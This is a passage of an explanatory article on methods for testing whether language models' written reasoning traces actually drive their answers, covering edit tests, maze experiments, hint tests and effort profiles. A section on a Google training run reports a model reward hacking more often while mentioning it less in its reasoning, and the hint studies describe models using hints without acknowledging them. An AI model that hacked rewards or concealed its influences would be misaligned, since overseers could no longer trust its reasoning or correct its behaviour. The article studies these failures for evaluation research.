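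For N traces, let I_j be the set of changes the tester makes to trace j, and |I_j| the number of changes. Let f_{j,i} be 1 if change i has the expected effect on the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

intervention faithfulness rate = (1/N) Σ_j (1/|I_j|) Σ_i f_{j,i}

If both changes to one trace have the expected effect, but only one of four changes to another does, the rate is 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%.

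Nwadike and colleagues let the expected effect be either a particular new answer, such as 18, or just a drop in accuracy. With the looser criterion, testers don't have to work out a new answer for every change. But a model that becomes less accurate after any unusual edit would score well on it, whether or not it was using the step. Testers can check for this by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a step, and confirming that the answer stays the same.

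### When the answer stays at 17

If the model still answers 17, it may have ignored the written number, or it may have detected that 3 × 4 isn't 13 and corrected the error. Both count as failures in the intervention faithfulness rate. A model that corrected every planted mistake would score zero, even though it must use a step in some way to detect the mistake in it.

Running the altered trace twice helps to tell these apart. In one run, the model continues freely. In the other, the tester adds "The final result is" right after the altered step, so the model has to answer immediately.

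| Answer when forced | Answer when free to continue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | The model used the altered number |
| 18 | 17, after writing that 3 × 4 is 12 | The model used the step, then repaired it in writing |
| 17 | 17, with no correction | The model ignored the step or recomputed it internally |

The last row is still ambiguous because 3 × 4 is easy enough to work out in a single forward pass. The tester can avoid this by using a step that the model can't recompute. For example, the model could look up the number of boxed cups in a stock database instead of getting it from the question. If the tester changes the database entry from 12 to 13, nothing in the question contradicts it, so a model that uses the entry should answer 18. The tester could also replace 3 × 4 with a product of two long numbers, after checking that the model can't multiply them without writing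 anything down.

Trying several wrong numbers also helps. A model that ignores the step should answer 17 whether the step contains 13 or 1,300, while a model that checks its steps will probably catch 1,300 more often than 13.

### Steps with little effect

Researchers began running tests like these on language models in 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, and found that the models could rationalize that answer without mentioning those features. Tamera Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the traces, cut them short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the answers often stayed the same. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models, despite their much longer traces, also used hints without acknowledging them.

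These studies mostly judged whole traces. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step in eleven open reasoning models, including some from 2026 that they added in a later revision. They cut a trace off after a given step, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with its full trace. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured the probability again. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. If E₁ and E₀ are the changes in probability in these two conditions,

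true-thinking score = ½ (|E₁| + |E₀|)

Suppose the model checks its work on the cups by writing "4 + 4 + 4 = 12". Altering the check may have no effect while the first line still gives the right product. But if the first line has been changed to 13, an intact check might bring the answer back to 17, which would show that the model can use the check. This is why Zhao and colleagues needed both conditions. They found that the models followed some checks of this kind but not others.

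On the MATH dataset, nearly 30% of the steps written by Nemotron3-Super-120B scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them changed the probability of the answer by an average of at most half a percentage point across the two conditions. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Quanta Magazine summarized this finding as 30% to 60% of thinking steps having minimal effect. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and they were mixed in with steps that mattered.

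The method probably underestimates early steps, because it forces an answer immediately after each one. In the river example, knowing that the Pegnitz flows into the Regnitz isn't enough to work out which sea the water reaches. A model that had to answer at that point would be guessing with or without the step, so the step would get a low score even though the rest of the search depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

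Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from what remained. Its accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But later steps often contain the results of earlier ones, so a model may be able to answer without the early steps even if it needed them to write the later ones.

In a training experiment that avoids this problem, researchers trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces from which they had removed the low-scoring half, then had it solve new problems from scratch. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. (The paper reports a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the traces became about a third shorter.) The model had therefore been writing many tokens it didn't need, though fewer than the share of low-scoring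 steps might suggest.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also test whether it is ignoring a step. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added this difference to the model's activity at a step it had ignored. The model often began to use that step, sometimes following a planted error and sometimes using a check to correct an earlier mistake.

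### Mazes solved after irrelevant traces

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that people shouldn't treat traces as records of reasoning. They accept that traces make models more accurate, but doubt that a trace leads to the answer in any logical way that a reader can follow. Their main evidence comes from maze experiments, which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Beyond Semantics*.

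The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, using only mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze on a 30 by 30 grid, a log of A* search solving it, and the correct path. The log recorded every square that A* added to or removed from its queue, with the distance covered and the estimated distance left. Because the format is strict, a program can replay a model's log and reject it if, for instance, the search enters a wall or removes a square from the queue before adding it.

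They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the log from a different maze. These logs looked like A* searches but had nothing to do with the maze they were paired with.

| Mazes | Logs in training | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
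| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The models with swapped logs did as well as the others on mazes without loops and far better on mazes with random walls. The first type of model got only 10% right without any logs, so the logs helped even when their content was irrelevant.

The models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found the right path. This happened in about 2% of correct solutions on the mazes without loops and 19% on the mazes with random walls. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that validity doesn't reliably predict a correct answer, because otherwise every correct answer would follow a valid log. Requiring a valid log every time is very strict, since one wrong number among thousands of tokens makes a log invalid, and a model could rely on such a log and still reach the goal. The result was more worrying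 in a separate test on longer searches than the model had trained on, where only 52% of correct paths followed a valid log.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the connection in one case. After more training that rewarded only correct paths, the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs for random walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid logs among its correct solutions fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%, so this training doesn't always weaken the connection. But it rewards a correct path whether or not the log is valid. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces.

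The experiment with swapped logs proves that a trace can be useful in training without meaning what it appears to mean, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on correct logs ignores their content. Using the content can help a model trained on correct logs, but not one trained only on irrelevant logs. Another experiment suggests that models trained on correct logs do use it. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs in a smaller training set, accuracy dropped, and it recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. They think that models need consistent traces more than correct ones, but it is hard to see why a few irrelevant logs would have lowered accuracy if the models had never used the content.

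The models may also do some of their searching after the log ends, as they write the answer. The answer is a list of moves written one at a time, and each move depends on the square the model has just reached, so the path is also a kind of trace. However, the model trained without logs wrote the same kind of path and usually failed.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained language model, and describe the results as largely consistent. But according to their appendix, this model did worse with swapped logs than with correct ones on every type of maze. A model that already understands language may have more trouble ignoring a log's content, or may be better at using a correct log.

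### Wrong steps in ordinary language

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe experiments closer to ordinary use. In one, they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions by first answering smaller ones, whose answers a program could check. Models trained on incorrect intermediate answers followed by the correct final answer did better than models trained on correct intermediate answers. Even the models trained on correct steps often wrote wrong steps before a right answer. The models already knew a great deal before fine-tuning, so they may have been able to answer many of the questions directly and may have learned little from the steps except the format.

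In another study they cite, a small model improved substantially after training on a larger model's solutions to maths and programming problems, even when most of the calculations in those solutions were wrong. The calculations may still have been useful to the larger model, because the small model could have learned which methods suit which problems and then done its own arithmetic correctly.

### When dots are enough

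The most extreme irrelevant trace has no content. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman at New York University trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Quanta Magazine reports that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

Dots can help because this problem splits into many small tasks that don't depend on each other. The network can check a different group of three at each dot and combine the results at the end. Each dot adds room for parallel work without adding serial depth. The models needed carefully designed training examples to learn to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model would benefit from writing dots.

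Problems with a large serial depth are different. Filler did not help on the bookshelf task, for example. Mazes may fall in between, since a network can join short stretches of corridor into longer ones in parallel. This could explain part of the success with swapped logs, but nobody has shown that the networks work this way.

A model may need to write out tokens to solve a problem without relying on what those tokens mean to a reader. Only a high intervention faithfulness rate would show that it does rely on their meaning.

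### Influences that the trace leaves out

A model can use every step in its trace and still omit something that affected the answer. Researchers usually test for this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its trace doesn't mention the professor, they count the trace as unfaithful.

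Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may merely be incomplete. A network combines a great many influences, and a readable account has to leave most of them out. They ran the hint test on three small Llama and Gemma models, using science and general-knowledge questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it. They then applied other tests to the same traces.

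Their strongest evidence comes from moving traces between prompts. Let p(question, trace) be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after a given question and trace. Call the plain question x and the version with a hint x_h, and let c and c_h be the traces the model writes for them. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the plain question with the trace it wrote when the prompt included the hint. Suppose the probability of B is 10% with the trace it wrote without the hint, and 35% with the trace it wrote with the hint. Neither the plain question nor the substituted trace mentions the professor, so the 25-point increase must come from the argument in the trace.

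With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The traces therefore helped produce the answers, and didn't only justify answers the models had already reached. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting code, the direct effect was usually larger, which is consistent with the model copying the answer and justifying it afterwards. Zaman and Srivastava also found indirect effects in two larger models, though in one, Qwen3-32B, the traces sometimes steered the model away from the hinted answer.

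In a simpler test, researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. Among traces that didn't mention the hint, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 72% for the larger models. In other settings the answer hardly ever changed, which means many traces that failed the hint test also had little effect on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one of Gemma's traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete, but repeated attempts would produce the same rise if mentions were random. If each trace had a 13% chance of a mention, 16 independent attempts would include at least one about 89% of the time. Someone who read a single trace would still miss the influence in most cases. For hints in the formatting code, extra attempts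 made little difference to the small models.

All the figures on mentions are uncertain because the language model used to identify them was inaccurate. It found only 31% of the traces that people judged to mention the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with the dots, using traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

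Their reply is convincing on whether the answer came from the written steps. If a hint leads the model to write an argument for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B, the steps did contribute to the answer. But a reader of the trace would not know that a professor's opinion had tipped the model towards B. Under the definition of faithfulness used here, the trace is faithful about the argument but not about the hint. Testers can avoid confusion by reporting separately whether the answer depends on the steps and whether the steps mention any influence they planted.

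### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results.

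The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and describe a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who only read the traces might have mistaken the drop in hacking-related words for a sign that the penalty was working.

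Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning could still help find them. But counting mentions would have given the wrong idea of whether hacking was rising or falling.

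The same thing could happen if developers used scores for written steps as training rewards. Testers would notice only if they could judge the solutions without relying on the trace, as Google could here.

### What outsiders can test when the trace is hidden

Most of these tests require the full trace and the ability to edit it. OpenAI hasn't published the raw chains of thought of its production models since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Users may see a summary instead. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought that two human experts prepared with help from another OpenAI model.

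Mathematicians can check whether the argument in such a summary is valid, but they can't tell from it whether the model made mistakes along the way, which ideas it tried and dropped, or whether it used the steps shown. They can't find out by editing the summary either, because the model doesn't take the summary as input. Asking the model to show its working in the final answer has a similar weakness, because the model may have already found the answer in its hidden trace before writing that working.

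Summaries can also mislead ordinary users. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which people saw answers they couldn't check themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary made them more likely to trust the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Outsiders can still change whatever they send to the model. They can add a hint to the question and see whether the answer changes, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they won't know whether the model or whoever wrote the summary left it out. They can also control the results of many tools. In the example of the cups, a tester who runs the stock database can change the entry from 12 to 13 without seeing any of the model's reasoning. An answer of 18 shows that the model used the entry, but not how it got from there to the total.

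For anything more, outsiders have to use models with downloadable weights, where they can edit traces and record internal activity. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that the results may not carry over to the leading closed models. The companies behind those closed models can run intervention tests on them, and could publish the intervention faithfulness rate without releasing the traces. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's choice of steps to change, unless it gave independent testers enough access to choose their own.

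## Does the system adapt its steps and stop for a reason?

Editing a written step can show that a model used it, but not why the model took that step next or why it stopped when it did. Nwadike and colleagues include both in their definition of reasoning, so a fixed script can pass the editing test without meeting either part of the definition.

### Accuracy at a series of budgets

They propose an anytime profile as a test. The tester limits the number of steps or tokens a model may use, measures its accuracy, and repeats this with other limits. If the budgets are b_1, …, b_K and Acc(b) is the accuracy at budget b, a single number summarises the profile:

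average = (1/K) Σ_k Acc(b_k)

Suppose one system recalls its answers and another searches for them.

| System | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls answers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Searches | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The searching system does better at the largest budget, but its average is much lower. Nwadike and colleagues intend the average to reward systems that need fewer steps, which is reasonable if steps cost money. But no method needs fewer steps than remembering the answer, so a high average can't be evidence of search.

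The shape of the profile isn't enough to show that a system adapts its steps either. A system could guess independently, with a one in ten chance of being right each time, and stop when it recognises the right answer. With 1, 3, 11 and 22 guesses, it would score about 0.10, 0.27, 0.69 and 0.90, almost the same as the searching system. It would stop for a reason, but none of its guesses would depend on earlier ones.

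The profile also leaves out the model's decision to stop, because the tester decides when to stop the model. A model that has the answer at step 4 and then writes another hundred steps can get the same profile as one that stops at step 4. For benchmarks with an explicit stop action, Nwadike and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a system stops too early or too late.

A better test uses new problems, varies their difficulty, and records where the system stops on its own. Suppose a list of invented rivers includes one that is two steps from the sea, one four steps away and one eight steps away. The tester asks which sea each river reaches and notes the smallest budget that gives the right answer.

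| System | Two steps away | Four steps away | Eight steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that stops at the sea | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Routine that always takes eight steps | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Recall, if the system has seen the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, if the list is new | never, except by luck | never, except by luck | never, except by luck |

All three questions use the same list, so a system can't tell from a question's length how much work it needs. Otherwise, it could simply write more for longer questions.

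### Do models write more when problems are harder?

Reasoning models often adapt their steps and stop for a reason, at least on problems they can solve. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave randomly generated problems to five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, computing parity, and finding the item at a given place in a list. Problem sizes ranged from 2 to 500 items.

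Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with problem size, and most of the fall occurred over about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. The length of correct answers grew as a power of problem size, and there was little sign that larger models gave shorter correct answers to problems of the same size.

This rules out a routine of fixed length, but not one that copies out the whole list and works through it from left to right, since adding 300 numbers that way takes more text than adding 30. Because Laber and colleagues measured length only for correct answers, their results don't show whether models stop early on problems they fail.

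In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 125 kinds of interactive puzzle, such as moving vehicles out of the way of a red car. A program generates new versions of each puzzle, and the model clicks and drags on a screen to solve them. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

The researchers ranked the puzzles by how often ten models failed them, then compared how much reasoning each model did on the hardest quarter and the easiest quarter.

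| Model | Thinking on the hardest quarter, relative to the easiest |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0 times |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max | at most 1.07 times |

Models with a higher ratio tended to solve more puzzles (r = 0.82), while models that did more thinking in total tended to solve fewer. GPT-6 Astra averaged 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved only 32% of the puzzles.

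This is closer to what the definition requires, because the puzzles are new and the stronger models put more effort into the harder ones. But harder puzzles may also take more moves, so a model that thinks a little before every move would do more thinking in total even if it never thought harder about any one move. The amount of thinking per move would be a better measure.

Ding and colleagues also raised the effort setting of four models from lowest to highest, which gives a rough anytime profile. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% to 74.4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6%. A flat profile doesn't prove recall, because the puzzles were newly generated and Gemini could hardly have recalled their answers.

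### Comparisons with human response times

Psychologists use response time to measure how much work a problem takes. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared people's response times with the length of models' chains of thought on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and syllogisms. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, which means that one measure accounts for between about 12% and about 79% of the variation in the other.

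Part of such a correlation could come from question length, since longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length on problems that involve choosing between explanations. Question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. After the researchers removed its effect, response times still correlated with the number of tokens that GPT-OSS-120B wrote.

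So models and people tend to take longer on the same problems, though perhaps for different reasons. A person may keep going because the work isn't finished, whereas a model may have learned in training that questions of a certain kind usually get long answers. The model could then write a long trace and stop at a point that doesn't depend on anything it found along the way.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six tasks. The match with human response times was nearly identical at all three settings, and they conclude that models acquire it in training. That fits a learned habit, but it also fits search, since a problem that needs twice as many steps as another should still need about twice as many at a higher setting. A better test to separate the two explanations would use pairs of problems that look equally hard, where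 one of each pair has a short solution that appears only after some work.

### Running on after the answer

A model that knows when it has reached its goal shouldn't write much more afterwards. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how much six open-weight models do write. They cut each trace at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. If L is the number of tokens up to a given point and P the accuracy there, with k* for the peak and n for the end of the trace, then

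overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

A trace of 8,000 tokens whose accuracy peaks at 3,000 tokens has an overthinking ratio of 62.5%. Across questions in mathematics, science and programming, the ratio averaged 64.3%, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below the peak.

The drop in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a model would answer correctly 80% of the time at each of 30 points. With 16 answers per point, there is about a 99% chance that the best point will have at least 15 correct. Accuracy would then seem to fall by about 14 points or more from that point, even though it had stayed at 80%. This may also explain why the drop was 17 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.8 on MATH-500, where the models' answers are more consistent.

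The extra length is harder to explain away, but not all of it is waste. Guan and colleagues used the answer key to find the peak, which the model can't do. If the model stopped as soon as it wrote down the right number, it would often stop without having checked it. One check is part of a search, because a search needs a test for when it is finished. A fifth check of the same result is harder to defend, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often goes through several rounds of checking after reaching the correct answer.

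Models can also stop too early. In one experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made a small model forget Dijkstra's algorithm and asked it to solve a problem that requires it. Without feedback from a verifier, models in this study made shorter and vaguer attempts each round. Some models gave up or attributed their failures to the testing environment.

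### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that models stop too early came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles, increased the size of each one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which accuracy neared zero |
|---|---|---|---|
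| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 or 9 discs |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
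| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | roughly in proportion to n | about 30 blocks |

Each model ran 25 times at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer traces up to a point, but near the size at which they began to fail, their traces became shorter, even though most runs were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

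Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. They took this as a sign that models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm leads straight to the solution, but the one for Checker Jumping tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would have to do a long search. Failure on Checker Jumping is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution.

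*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, replied within days. Its most damaging objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across with a boat for three people, yet the models scored zero on these puzzles. Apple's revised paper leaves them out. It also points out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

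Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much text a model would write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the output limit. Apple has since removed the sizes above 12. But accuracy collapsed at 8 or 9 discs, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen answers that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If so, the shorter traces reflect a decision about length, but it is still a decision to stop before reaching the goal.

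Marking a whole solution wrong for one bad move also makes a sudden collapse more likely. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish 8 discs about 8% of the time, and 10 discs almost never. Apple replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose its most probable token, but a model can make mistakes without random sampling. The data on first errors provide a better reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate wouldn't predict.

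Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though there were few trials. The program is in many textbooks, so this shows that the models know the method, but they could have recalled it from memory. The original version of the puzzle doesn't test much search either, because a system can find each move by applying a simple rule, without weighing alternatives. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which sides with Apple, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

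River Crossing with three pairs is the strongest part of Apple's case. The puzzle has a short solution, and finding it requires looking ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training, which would fit the view that models retrieve familiar sequences of steps.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Kambhampati thinks the collapse marks the limit of what a model's training covers, a limit that newer models have extended unevenly. Both explanations could fit the scores. Bubeck added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but no one seems to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on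 these newer models.

A rerun should separate the effect of answer length from the effect of hard decisions. The tester could set up a position halfway through a solution and ask only for the next move, which takes one line however many discs there are. If effort still declined on the hardest positions, answer length couldn't be the reason.

### Changing the evidence midway

Trace length is only indirect evidence that a system's steps depend on what it has found. Kim and Kim propose changing what the system finds and checking whether the right part of its behaviour changes. They use ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests in which a solver must work out the rules. The first two versions show pairs of coloured grids, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games.

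Some of their comparisons are between tasks. In one puzzle from the first version, coloured pixels drop down their columns. A related puzzle adds a grey background but keeps the rule, so a solver that understood the first puzzle should still succeed. In a third, connected pixels drop together as one object, so the solver has to change its method. Testers need both kinds of change, because a system that ignores its input will look stable when the rule stays the same, and an erratic system will look responsive when the rule changes.

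Other comparisons take place within a single task. In the ARC-AGI-3 game r11L, the player has to move a purple object to a target using two connected endpoints, one white and one dark grey. Clicking a black cell moves the white endpoint there. Clicking the dark-grey endpoint swaps their roles. Suppose an agent believes that the white endpoint can move and the dark-grey one can't. The tester copies the game at that moment and continues it in four ways, with the same budget for each.

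| What happens next | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A click on the dark-grey endpoint swaps the two roles | Drop the belief that the dark-grey endpoint is fixed |
| A click on a black cell moves the white endpoint | Keep the belief that the white endpoint moves |
| A click on a light-grey obstacle moves nothing | Keep both beliefs |
| Nothing new | Carry on |

An agent that clicks at random may also finish the level, so testers have to compare behavior across the four branches to tell whether an agent revised its belief. An agent that did should start using the dark-grey endpoint after the swap, but not after clicking an obstacle. One that only samples new attempts will behave much the same in all four. Each branch has to be repeated several times, since a single change could be chance.

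Earlier failures can also help a system. Suppose a puzzle has ten equally likely solutions and each failed attempt rules out one. A system that uses this information has a one in ten chance on its first attempt and, if it keeps failing, a one in five chance on its sixth and certain success on its tenth. A system that guesses independently has a one in ten chance on every attempt. A tester should compare attempts on the same puzzle, because in a mixed set the easy puzzles tend to be solved first, which lowers the success rate on later attempts.

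Kim and Kim don't report results for any model. The game also poses a practical problem because the agent chooses its own clicks, so the tester may have to make the revealing click for it. The agent might treat what that click reveals differently from something it discovered itself.

### How well do models revise a wrong belief?

Reasoning models often write as if they were revising. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports self-correction in about 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for comparable models without the same training. These rates don't show whether the evidence justified the corrections.

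Ding and colleagues studied 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the traces, and an author who checked 50 of them agreed with 92% of its labels. In 68% of the attempts, the mistaken belief that decided the outcome appeared within the first two steps. The model questioned that belief in 89% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%.

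That last figure makes models look worse at revision than they are, because a model that corrects its mistake in time will often solve the puzzle, and the attempt won't be among the failures. A more telling result is that in 36 of the 58 attempts where the model worked out the correct solution with some support for it, the model went back to its first belief anyway. In one of those 36, it correctly calculated where a falling block would land, stated the result, then submitted the cell it had chosen at the start.

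Many of these attempts also ended without a good reason to stop. In 55% of them, the model clicked the submit button while still unsure, expecting feedback and a second chance.

ARC-AGI-3 has exposed similar failures in leading closed models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 stuck to a false theory about a timer in one game and clicked around on that basis. In another game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that objects were mirrored, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and other games instead of acting on that idea. Stronger models have appeared since, so these examples may no longer be typical.

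Kim and Kim recommend changing the evidence while holding everything before it fixed, but none of these studies did so. The puzzles in *TuringSpace* would suit this test because the program can recreate any puzzle exactly. A tester could bring a model to the same point twice, show it a blocked move in one run and a clear path in the other, and compare what it does next.

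## Are right answers enough?

Checking steps, editing traces and changing the evidence midway all take much more work than counting right answers. Nwadike and colleagues think anyone who claims a model reasons should do at least some of this work, and they rank such claims by how much of it the testers have done.

| Level | What testers report | What the report can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers only | The model can do the task |
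| 1 | Answers and a trace that nobody has tested | The model can do the task and writes steps along the way |
| 2 | Answers and a trace whose steps someone has checked | The model can do the task, and a known share of its steps are correct |

At Level 2, Nwadike and colleagues recommend adding tests of whether the answer depends on the steps and whether the model adjusts its number of steps to the problem. Even at Level 0, testers should report the prompt format, sampling settings, number of attempts per question, token limit and any tools the model could use, along with the percentage score. Nwadike and colleagues also ask benchmark designers to supply a program that generates new problems, a checker and a standard format for steps. If a benchmark can't support such checks, they would call it a test of task performance and wouldn't treat a high score as strong evidence of reasoning.

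Level 2 doesn't fit their own definition very well, because it doesn't cover how a system chooses its steps or when it stops. The fixed script for the river list and a model that recited a textbook proof from memory would both get full marks. The tests that do address the definition are optional, presumably because few testers can run them.

### Grading an announcement from OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced the unit distance result in May. It came from an evaluation in which the company gave a new general-purpose reasoning model a collection of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company published the proof, an abridged chain of thought and a chart of how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. The announcement doesn't give the number of problems in the collection or the number the model failed to solve, so the result falls short of Level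 0 as a benchmark score.

The level for the single problem depends on which text counts as the trace. If the proof is the trace, the result reaches Level 2, because outside mathematicians checked the argument. Nwadike and colleagues accept proofs as traces and consider proof-writing benchmarks especially suitable for Level 2. But a finished proof leaves out the dead ends, and the only public record of them is a rewritten summary, so the result reaches Level 1 at most as evidence about the search. The chart resembles a profile of accuracy at different budgets, but OpenAI made it for a problem it already knew the model could solve.

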